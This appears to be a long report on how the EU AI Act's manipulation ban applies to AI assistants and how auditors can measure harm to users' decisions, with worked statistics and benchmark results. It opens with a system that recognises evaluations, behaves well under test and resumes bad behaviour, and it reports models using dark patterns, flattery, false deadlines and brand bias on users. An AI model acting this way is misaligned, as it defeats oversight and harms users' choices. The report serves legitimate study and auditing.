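A system may learn to recognise when someone is evaluating it, behave well during the evaluation and then resume its bad behaviour. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that the ban may cover if significant harm is reasonably likely. An auditor who used only tests the system could recognise would pass such a system.

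### Distortion, persuasion and harm

The European Commission interprets "material distortion" using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under that directive, an authority has to show that a practice was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. It does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The test is not statistical, so no fixed share of customers has to be affected. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. A trader can also mislead consumers with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way.

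The Commission would apply similar reasoning to AI. An authority would ask whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. If an assistant adapts its approach to each user, an average may not be informative, and the authority may look at particular people instead.

On this reading, the distortion need not have happened yet, but there must be enough indication that it is likely. The Commission mentions scientific methods and information about the system's real-life effects as ways to show this. An auditor could therefore run an experiment with volunteers without first finding a customer who had been harmed. The AI Act leaves room for such work because it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. The Act also exempts development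 work before a product's release, but that exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

A court might be stricter. Article 5(1)(a) uses the word "causing" for making people take a different decision, and a company could argue that a likely change is not enough. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act. An auditor will have a stronger case with evidence that decisions actually changed than with evidence only that they were likely to.

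The Commission separates manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness, and does not treat advertising as manipulative in itself. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its aims, gives accurate and relevant information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Analysing customers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to support them better, is persuasion, but secretly reading their emotions to offer a higher price at a weak moment is manipulation. Consent also matters, so a language course may use subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and agree.

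An assistant that is open about its techniques can still fall under the ban, because Recital 29 extends it to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Many cases could also fall between the Commission's two categories. Suppose the savings assistant accurately and enthusiastically recommends its owner's expensive fund and states the fee, but never mentions that the owner earns more from it. It has told no lies but has not explained its aims, so it does not clearly belong in either category under the guidelines.

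On harm, the Commission has answered BEUC's old objection, because financial and economic losses now count. To decide whether harm is significant, it looks at:

- how severe the harm is, including effects that accumulate
- how many people it affects and how intensely
- whether those people are especially vulnerable
- how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

It sets no figure. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall short, while injuries with serious effects on health do not.

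The saver's loss shows how difficult the judgement can be. Suppose she invests €10,000 for 30 years in the more expensive fund. It grows by 4% a year after fees, while the cheap fund grows by 5% because it charges one percentage point less. After a year she is €100 worse off. After 30 years the gap is about €10,800, a quarter of what she would have had. The harm looks reversible because she could switch funds at any time, but she will switch only if she finds out about the loss. If the same assistant advises 50,000 people, the scale of the harm also counts against the company.

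### The evidence for each condition

The Commission groups the requirements of Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. The first is that a company sold, put into service or used an AI system. An auditor can plan for the other three more easily by splitting them into smaller parts. All four must hold at once, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

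| What the law requires | Evidence that could prove it | Hardest gap |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Repeated test conversations, checks of statements against facts, the operator's hidden instructions | Separating a pattern from occasional errors, and spotting tricks that use only true statements |
| The objective or the effect of distorting behaviour | For the objective, instructions and design documents; for the effect, an experiment with users | The company holds the documents, and volunteers may not behave like customers |
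| Material distortion | The size of the change in people's choices compared with a baseline | No agreed size counts as "material" |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Questions about options, costs and risks, put to people who used the assistant and people who did not | Someone may know the facts and still give in to pressure |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Random assignment of people to the assistant or to a baseline | The result describes a group, not what one particular user would have done |
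| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Account or medical records, or a projection of losses | Harm may take years and have other causes, and the law sets no threshold |

Experiments help most with the middle four conditions. To show harm, an auditor will usually need records of what happened to people afterwards, or a well-supported forecast.

If the assistant was given hidden sales instructions, the saver now has a reasonably strong case. The false deadline is a deceptive technique, the instructions are evidence of an objective, and an experiment could show whether people who use the assistant make worse choices than people who read the fact sheet. The company's best remaining argument is that her loss is not significant.

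The flattery case depends on what "otherwise" means. The user had already chosen the expensive fund, so she would have bought it without the assistant. But an assistant that did not flatter her might have mentioned the fee and changed her mind. In the law, "otherwise" most naturally means without the forbidden technique, which favours a comparison with the assistant that does not flatter. To make that comparison, an auditor would have to build or configure an assistant that is identical except that it does not flatter, and then argue that without the flattery it would also have mentioned the fee.

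The ban probably doesn't cover the out-of-date fee, which would count as an incidental error, at least if the company warned users about mistakes and had safeguards. A lawyer could argue that personal finance is a sensitive area, since the Commission's list gives only examples. Even so, the ban mostly doesn't address the harm to users' decisions when they rely too much on an honest but mistaken assistant.

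For an ordinary purchase, consumer law remains the easier route, because it has no threshold of significant harm.

### What counts as an informed decision

The AI Act does not define an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues proposed a definition with four facets:

1. The person fully comprehends the relevant information, the possible outcomes and the alternatives.
2. The information is accurate and sufficient, and nobody withholds anything crucial.
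3. The decision is free of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques.
4. The person understands how far the AI system may be influencing the choice.

The Commission's guidelines later described an informed decision similarly, as one that requires knowledge of the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's behaviour.

An auditor can turn most of this into tests. For the savings assistant, the auditor can test the second facet by checking whether the answers state the correct fee. To test the first and fourth, the auditor can ask users which fund costs more, how much the difference would be over 20 years, and whether the assistant's owner earns more from one of the funds.

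However, "full comprehension" is too strict a standard. Few people fully understand any fund they buy, with or without an assistant, so an auditor who applied the definition literally would find nearly every decision uninformed. The law requires that the system *impaired* the person's ability to make an informed decision, so the auditor needs a comparison. It would be useful to show that people understood less after talking to the assistant than similar people who had read the fact sheet.

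The third facet would make the impairment condition redundant, because if a decision counts as uninformed whenever someone used a manipulative technique, proving the technique also proves the impairment. Lawmakers listed the two separately, so an auditor should leave this facet out of the measure of understanding and prove the technique on its own.

Franklin and colleagues also give a test for intent, drawn from earlier work by Ashton. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Under the Commission's reading, an auditor does not need to show intent, but the test could help separate a systematic pattern from an incidental one. An auditor with access to the hidden instructions could change which fund earns the company more and see whether the false deadline moves to the other fund, which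 would show that the deadline was not incidental.

There were calls for the law to cover preferences as well as behaviour. An assistant might gradually change what someone likes or values, and the harm might appear only much later. The Commission mentions opinions and beliefs when it explains distortion, but Article 5(1)(a) still requires the distortion to lead to a decision. An auditor who finds only that an assistant has changed people's preferences has not yet found a violation.

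### Harm that builds up over months

A harder case is harm that builds up slowly. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act: Large Language Model Chatbots and the Danger of Mirrors*, argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent it. A chatbot may reinforce a daily user's low mood over weeks or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant.

Krook's main example is a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blames the chatbot. Krook sees several obstacles to applying the ban. Someone would have to show that the chatbot manipulated him purposefully, although the company gained nothing from his death. They would also have to show that the conversations caused his death, although he was already in despair. Krook considers whether talk of heaven might have "primed" him, meaning that it steered his later behaviour without his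 noticing. But Krook accepts that this would be hard to prove in court, because researchers doubt how well subliminal techniques work.

The European Commission's guidelines clarify much of the ban's scope. The Commission says that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be apparent at first, and that the ban can apply however long the harm takes to develop, provided it is reasonably likely. Its example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission also says the ban doesn't require an intention to harm. Krook relied on a recital from Parliament's 2023 draft that treated intention largely as a question of what the company could foresee, and the Commission keeps foreseeability as part of its test.

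The guidelines are much less helpful for proving that a system caused harm. Harm does not count if it comes from factors outside the system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their own life, and a company would say something similar about the man in Belgium.

Krook responds by citing the British inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos related to depression and self-harm to her, and the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The case shows that an official can trace harm to an accumulation of material, but it is not a precedent for the AI Act because the coroner was in another country and answering a different legal question. Krook is therefore right that slow harm will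 be difficult to prove, but the ban covers it.

Krook also doubts that it helps to tell users they are talking to an AI, though the Commission treats a visible notice as reducing the risk of deception. In a study funded by Meta, people were more likely to trust an application when they knew it used AI, while other studies have found more distrust. An auditor should test how a notice affects users' decisions before giving the company credit for it.

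The guidelines have not removed the uncertainty. A law clinic at the French university Sciences Po worked on BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) and tested the companion chatbots Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concluded that unclear definitions still limit the use of Article 5 against such products.

### Enforcement in December 2026

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file one. An outside researcher with good evidence could therefore start the process without the power to demand documents.

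In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, to December 2027, but did not delay the ban on manipulation. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, lists the existing prohibitions among the rules the amendments left unaffected.

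The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. They are much easier to audit than the ban on manipulation. According to Cooley, a provider can break the new rules if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and it lacks reasonable safeguards. An auditor can test for this by examining the system and its output, without showing that anyone made a worse decision.

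The omnibus changed who enforces the ban on manipulation. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group also developed the general-purpose model behind it, as with ChatGPT. A national authority would normally still oversee a savings app that runs on another company's model, and national authorities also keep the lead for financial institutions. Two assistants with the same fault could therefore have different enforcers.

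No case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December 2026, though an authority may investigate a company without announcing it. For now, the meaning of "material" and "significant" comes from non-binding guidelines that give no numbers. An auditor who wants to reach a verdict has to choose a measure of harm to decisions, set a threshold and defend both.

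## How harm to a decision can be defined and measured

Most measures of harm to decisions compare what people do with an assistant to what similar people do without it. This comparison can establish an average effect, but it usually can't identify which individuals the assistant harmed. The result also depends on what counts as "without it".

### The four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An outsider can observe some of these much better than others.

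| Axis | Question | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Did training reward the system for changing people? | Little, without the company's training records |
| Intent | Does the system influence people systematically, as if it were planning? | Some of it, through repeated tests |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Some of it, by questioning users |
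| Harm | Are people worse off than they would otherwise have been? | The average effect, through an experiment |

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive using a causal influence diagram, which links the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. Suppose a company trains its savings assistant to maximise fund sales. A path then runs from the assistant's answer, through the saver's opinion of the fund, to the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to change her opinion. An outsider can guess at this diagram from the company's business model but can't confirm it. Even a confirmed incentive is weak evidence of manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it, and a system without the incentive may still imitate manipulative text in its training data.

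Carroll and colleagues suggest testing for intent by checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence. An auditor could invent two savers, one who ignores praise but responds to deadlines and one who does the reverse. If the assistant shifts in each conversation towards the tactic that works on that saver, it is behaving as though it had a goal. If it flatters and hurries both savers equally, the technique may just be part of its usual style.

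Covertness and harm depend on the user, so an auditor has to study people as well as the system. Auditors measure harm by comparing groups, because nobody can observe the same saver making the same decision both with and without the assistant.

### The difference between two groups

Suppose an auditor recruits 2,000 people and assigns them at random to two groups of 1,000. One group chooses between the two funds after reading the fact sheet, and the other after talking to the assistant. The high-fee fund is chosen by 40% of the fact-sheet group and 52% of the assistant group. (All figures in the savings example are invented.) Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

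The simplest measure is the difference between the two shares, where p₁ is the share choosing the high-fee fund with the assistant and p₀ the share without it:

difference = p₁ − p₀ = 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

Another sample of people would give a slightly different answer. With n people in each group, the usual 95% interval is:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n] = 0.12 ± 0.043

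The interval runs from about 7.7 to 16.3 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead, including the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] = (0.52/0.48) ÷ (0.40/0.60) = 1.625

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Readers often misinterpret odds ratios. In this case, the assistant produced 30% more purchases of the high-fee fund (520 instead of 400), not 62.5% more, as 1.625 might suggest. The same odds ratio can describe a much smaller effect in percentage points. If 2% of people chose the fund without the assistant, an odds ratio of 1.625 would mean that about 3.2% chose it with the assistant. An auditor should therefore publish both shares along with any odds ratio.

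### Which users the assistant moved

The 12-point difference means that the assistant moved at least 12% of its users to the worse fund. The share could be higher, because the assistant may also have moved some people to the better fund, and each of them cancels out one person who went the other way.

The table shows the two extremes. In both columns, 40% of people choose the high-fee fund without the assistant and 52% with it.

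| What people would do | Fewest people harmed | Most people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cheap fund without the assistant, the expensive one with it | 12% | 52% |
| Choose the expensive fund without the assistant, the cheap one with it | 0% | 40% |
| Choose the expensive fund either way | 40% | 0% |
| Choose the cheap fund either way | 48% | 8% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives general limits for this problem. Applied to the savings example, they are:

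lowest share harmed = p₁ − p₀ = 12% (or zero, if the difference is negative)

highest share harmed = the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀ = the smaller of 52% and 60% = 52%

A larger experiment would measure p₁ and p₀ more precisely, but it would not bring the two limits together. Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest possible without further information about the people involved. At the upper limit, the assistant would have to reverse the choices of 92% of its users, which is hard to believe. But the figures are consistent with it, so ruling it out requires a judgement about how people behave.

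If half of users choose well both with and without the assistant, its average effect is zero. The assistant may have changed nobody's choice, or it may have helped half of all users and harmed the other half. Kallus therefore argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

Information about users can narrow the range. Suppose half the people in each group are new to investing. Among these beginners, the share choosing the expensive fund rises from 70% to 95% with the assistant. Among experienced investors, it falls from 10% to 9%. The overall shares are still 40% and 52%, but the assistant must have harmed between 25% and 30% of beginners and at most 9% of experienced investors, or between 12.5% and 19.5% of users overall. The auditor also learns that beginners are at greater risk.

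*Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains that observing the same people more than once can also help. An auditor could ask people to choose a fund, let them talk to the assistant and then ask them to choose again to see who switched. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so a comparison group should also choose twice, without the assistant. People who have already committed to a fund may respond differently from those who ask the assistant before forming an opinion.

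These limits matter when a case concerns one particular customer. Of the 52% of customers who bought the expensive fund after talking to the assistant, at least 12 percentage points, and perhaps all 52, bought it because of the assistant. If nothing else is known about one of these buyers, the chance that the assistant changed her choice is between 23% and 100%. The experiment can establish that the assistant causes people like her to take decisions they would "not otherwise have taken", but it can't by itself establish that she took such a decision, or even that she probably did.

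### From changed choices to losses

A changed choice may cost someone a few euros or a large part of their savings. If the auditor knows which option is best, the loss is:

loss = value of the best option − value of the option chosen

The savings example suits this measure because the two funds hold nearly the same shares, so the cheaper one is better for almost everyone. In the earlier calculation, a saver who put €10,000 into the expensive fund ended up about €10,800 worse off after 30 years. The average loss from using the assistant is the difference in shares multiplied by this cost:

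average loss = 0.12 × €10,800 ≈ €1,300 per user

The 95% interval runs from about €830 to €1,760. Unlike the number of people harmed, this average does not depend on how many users moved in each direction, as long as a switch to the better fund saves as much as a switch to the worse fund costs. It does depend heavily on the time horizon. After one year, a switch has cost only €100, and the average loss is €12.

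An auditor will usually have to project such losses, because researchers can't ethically inflict them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore kept the stakes in their experiments low. They recorded participants' beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked them to commit in principle, and finally to commit money.

Counting the people harmed and calculating the average loss can lead to different verdicts. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, call these two approaches counterfactual and interventionist harm. They show that counting can rank options in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics:

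| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 dies; the rest still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half recover with side effects; half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1 in 6 recovers without side effects; the rest develop a less resistant form |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. These comparisons rank the treatments in a circle because they count how many patients do better or worse without measuring by how much. If outcomes are scored from 1 for death to 6 for full recovery, all three treatments have the same average score, 3.5.

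The same thing could happen when a company updates an assistant. Each version might help more people than it harms compared with the previous version, while the latest might harm more people than it helps compared with the original fact sheet. This can't happen with only two possible outcomes, such as a cheap fund and an expensive one, but it can with a longer list of funds. Comparing average losses avoids this problem, but it requires the auditor to put a value on every outcome, and a good average can hide a minority who lose heavily. An auditor should report both measures and compare every version with the same baseline.

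### Too much reliance or too little

Researchers in a separate field study whether people follow AI advice when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found no agreed measure of this.

Ten of the studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which a person is over-reliant whenever they end up following wrong advice and under-reliant whenever they reject correct advice. The weakness of this view is that the person may have held the same wrong opinion before the advice. The saver who had chosen the expensive fund before the assistant flattered her would count as over-reliant, even if the assistant had no effect.

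Another ten use measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. In words:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people correct after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

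relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose 100 people first choose the cheap fund, correctly, and the assistant then recommends the expensive one. If 70 of them keep their choice, relative self-reliance is 0.70, and the other 30 have over-relied on the assistant. Suppose another 100 first choose the expensive fund and the assistant then recommends the cheap one. If 45 switch, relative AI reliance is 0.45, and the other 55 have relied on the assistant too little. These measures exclude the flattered saver, because her first choice and the assistant's advice were both wrong. An auditor who used only these measures would miss any harm from flattery that stopped people from reconsidering a bad plan.

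The other two studies keep such cases. They classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the result was good or bad, so when wrong advice confirms a wrong first answer, it counts as "detrimental reliance".

How often people follow advice does not by itself measure harm. In a European Commission experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, even though the consequences for job and loan applicants differed.

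When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully. Suppose a saver guesses that the higher fee will cost her €4,000 over 30 years. The assistant estimates €1,000, and she settles on €2,200. She moved €1,800 of the €3,000 between her guess and the assistant's, so the weight of advice is 1,800 ÷ 3,000, or 0.6. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down.) This measures how far the assistant moved her but not whether her estimate improved. The true cost is about €10,800, so the advice made her estimate worse.

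*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the conventional approach to measuring reliance can give contradictory results. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet in such studies, most of the lost performance often comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

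Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. People over-rely if their level exceeds that of a perfectly rational person with the same information.

For example, suppose savers disagree with an assistant on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On 60 questions the assistant links to a current fact sheet, and it is right 54 times. On the other 40 it gives no link and is right 16 times. A rational saver who knew these rates would follow the assistant only when it gave a link, and would get 78 answers right. Real savers might also follow it on 60 questions but ignore the links when choosing which ones. They would get only about 54 right, even though their reliance level matches the rational saver's.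 If they always followed the assistant, they would get 70 right.

Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, a failure to tell good advice from bad. They calculate it as:

discrimination loss = (best score possible at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (best possible score − score from always following the better of the AI and one's own judgement)

Here the ratio is (78 − 54) ÷ (78 − 70) = 3, so the savers lose three times as much as they could have gained by combining their judgement with the assistant's. Making the links more prominent might solve the problem, but telling savers to trust the assistant less would not.

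All these measures suit a system that gives one recommendation at a clear moment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why reliance is harder to measure in conversation. An assistant may argue for both funds and recommend neither, or influence the saver gradually by deciding which questions to discuss. She may also accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. Comparing groups avoids this difficulty, because the auditor needs only the final choices.

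### The choice of baseline

The 12-point difference depends on the fact sheet. Other baselines could give quite different results:

| Baseline | Share choosing the expensive fund | Effect of the assistant (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 58% | 6 points better |
| Fact sheet | 40% | 12 points worse |
| Search engine | 47% | 5 points worse |
| Same assistant without sales instructions | 30% | 22 points worse |
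| Human adviser paid by commission | 60% | 8 points better |

Each of these comparisons is valid for a different purpose. Comparing the assistant with no help shows whether it is better than nothing. Comparing it with a version without sales instructions isolates their effect, so that version is the most useful baseline for proving manipulation. To estimate how much harm the assistant does in practice, the auditor should compare it with whatever its customers would otherwise have relied on, which may be a mixture of search engines, friends and guesswork.

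A company could choose a baseline that makes its product look good. For example, it could compare its assistant with commission-paid advisers and report an improvement, even though most of its customers would never have consulted an adviser. The auditor should therefore choose the baseline before collecting data and justify it with evidence about what customers usually do.

The content of a baseline matters as well as its type. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the AI to favour one option, and they selected information cards for the comparison group that did the same. Their results therefore show how much more a conversation with the AI changed people than one-sided text did. A comparison with balanced text could have given a different result.

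Choosing an alternative to compare against is harder for an assistant that people use every day. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem for systems that recommend online content, where the alternative could be a random selection, posts in order of date, a competitor's system or no platform at all. A companion chatbot raises a similar question, because without it a lonely user might call a friend, use a rival chatbot or sit alone.

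### Understanding, awareness and regret

To assess process harm, an auditor needs to examine people's reasoning as well as their final choices, because the choices alone do not show how people reached them. Someone may buy the cheap fund by luck after a misleading conversation, or buy the expensive one with full knowledge of the fee.

Comprehension is the easiest part to measure, because both groups can take the same short test on fees and risks. If people who read the fact sheet answer seven of ten questions correctly and the assistant's users answer five, the assistant has left its users less informed than the fact sheet would have. The questions should cover facts that matter to the choice, because an assistant could teach people a lot about a fund's history without mentioning its fee.

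Awareness of influence is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that users may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. An auditor could avoid the leading question by choosing at random which fund the assistant promotes and then asking users which one it favoured, if either. If their answers are no better than guesses, the promotion is covert. But awareness doesn't rule out manipulation. Franklin and colleagues point out that a guilt trip can work on people who know exactly what is happening.

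Questionnaires about trust can't replace observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system tended to follow its advice more, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Later regret can reveal harm that people did not notice at the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. The saver may approve only because she still doesn't know about the fee, so the auditor should tell her how much it is before asking whether she would make the same choice again. The people who read the fact sheet should get the same information and question. Some of them will regret their choice too, perhaps because markets have fallen, so only the difference in regret between the groups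 is evidence of harm by the assistant.

### Decisions without a right answer

Most of the formulas need a correct answer, and many decisions people discuss with assistants have none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice. No auditor can say whether a stranger should leave a dull, stable job for an offer in another city.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by results, including whether users achieved their goals and maintained their well-being, with follow-up days or weeks later. They suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the assistant and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition is too broad because it ignores luck and what would have happened otherwise. A saver who follows excellent advice just before a market crash would count as over-reliant. Outcomes are much more informative when the auditor compares them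 between randomly assigned groups.

An auditor could also judge decisions by each person's own standards. Before the conversation, the auditor could ask people to rank what matters to them in a job, such as pay, security and closeness to family. Afterwards, the auditor could check whether people who used the assistant chose jobs that matched their rankings less often than people who did not. The comprehension test is still useful, because people can misunderstand a job offer even if nobody knows whether they should accept it.

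This approach fails if the assistant changes the standards themselves. After months of conversation, a user who once valued family most might come to value pay most, choose accordingly and feel no regret. The auditor can at least measure the change by asking both groups about their priorities at the start and the end:

effect on preferences = (change with the assistant) − (change without it)

Subtracting the second change matters because people's preferences also change on their own. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly treats a shift in belief as a measurable early effect of manipulation. But no formula can classify a change of preference as harm. A good teacher changes what students care about, and many students are grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they would want, for example how much time they would like to spend on a platform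 next month. An auditor could then check whether the system moved them towards or away from that wish. They acknowledge that this still involves value judgements, since there may be wishes a company should not serve.

### How large a study must be

A study that finds no harm does not necessarily show that an assistant is safe, because it may have too few participants to detect the harm. With 100 people per group, the savings assistant's 12-point effect would fail to reach statistical significance about six times in ten.

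*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study did not rule out a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20, so explanations might have reduced the rate to roughly 32% or raised it to roughly 44%. Readers could easily misinterpret this result as evidence that explanations had no effect.

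To declare an assistant safe, the auditor must first decide how much harm is small enough to accept. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. The assistant passes only if the whole 95% interval lies below the margin. If the assistant truly does no harm, the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance of passing is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ margin²

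Here p is the share who choose the expensive fund in either group. With p at 40%, the formula gives these sizes:

| Margin | People needed in each group | Average loss at the margin, over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 2,000 | €540 per user |
| 2 points | About 12,600 | €216 per user |
| 1 point | About 50,400 | €108 per user |

Halving the margin of error requires a study four times as large. Most studies of reliance are far too small for this purpose. Those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants. If a study of that size had two groups and each person made one decision, the margin would be about 11 percentage points in either direction. Researchers can gain precision by asking each person to make many decisions, but that is harder when every decision follows a long conversation.

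The right margin depends on how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. With a margin of 5 percentage points, an assistant with 50,000 users could pass while causing nearly 2,500 more bad purchases than the fact sheet would. A regulator may consider that acceptable for a choice between phone contracts but not for retirement savings. Someone other than the company should set the margin, and should do so before seeing the results.

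The required numbers also apply separately to each kind of user for whom the auditor wants to call the assistant safe. In the example with beginners and experienced investors, nearly all the harm fell on the beginners. To show that an assistant is safe for beginners, an auditor therefore needs thousands of beginners in each study group, however many other people take part.

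## Tests of what assistants say

An experiment needs thousands of volunteers to show that an assistant does not harm users' decisions. Without recruiting volunteers, an auditor can question the assistant thousands of times before any customer uses it. These tests measure the assistant's tendency to use manipulative techniques.

### How to build a test

An auditor could test the savings assistant in five steps:

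1. Write scenarios. One saver has €10,000 and no opinion, another already wants the expensive fund, and a third is in a hurry.
2. Turn each scenario into a conversation. The simplest way is to send one fixed message. For a longer exchange, a second language model can play the saver and respond to whatever the assistant writes.
3. List the forbidden techniques and define each one, such as inventing a deadline or leaving out the fee.
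4. Have a grading model read every conversation and mark the techniques it finds.
5. Ask people to label a sample of the same conversations without seeing the grader's marks, then compare the two sets of labels.

Researchers often have a language model write most of the scenarios. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour they tested. The model also rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the 2,000 with the highest ratings, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and took the most typical message from each group. This method produces varied messages with little human effort, but every message is still one model's imitation of a user.

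An audit also needs enough conversations to catch rare errors. If the assistant invents a deadline in 1% of conversations, an auditor who runs 100 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it happen. The auditor would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 50,000 users each had one conversation with the assistant, about 500 of them would read a false deadline.

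### Manipulation that nobody requested

Some tests check whether a model manipulates users without being told to. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They sent 660 messages to 14 models, the newest from 2024, and had three models grade each reply.

| Category | What the graders looked for | Share of replies |
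|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

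The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are old, and the figures do not measure ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke each pattern. The average also combines very different faults. For Mistral 7B, 93% of the relevant replies fostered false friendship, but only 1% favoured the model's own maker. Harmful generation may not involve influencing the user, since the user may have asked for the misinformation. An auditor of the savings assistant would learn more from the score for brand bias, the closest category, than from the average.

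Sturgeon and colleagues instead tested whether assistants leave users in charge of their own lives. They tested six behaviours, sending 500 messages for each to 25 models. OpenAI's o3 graded each reply, starting at ten points and deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What earned a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting the user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
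| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

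Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on important decisions, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

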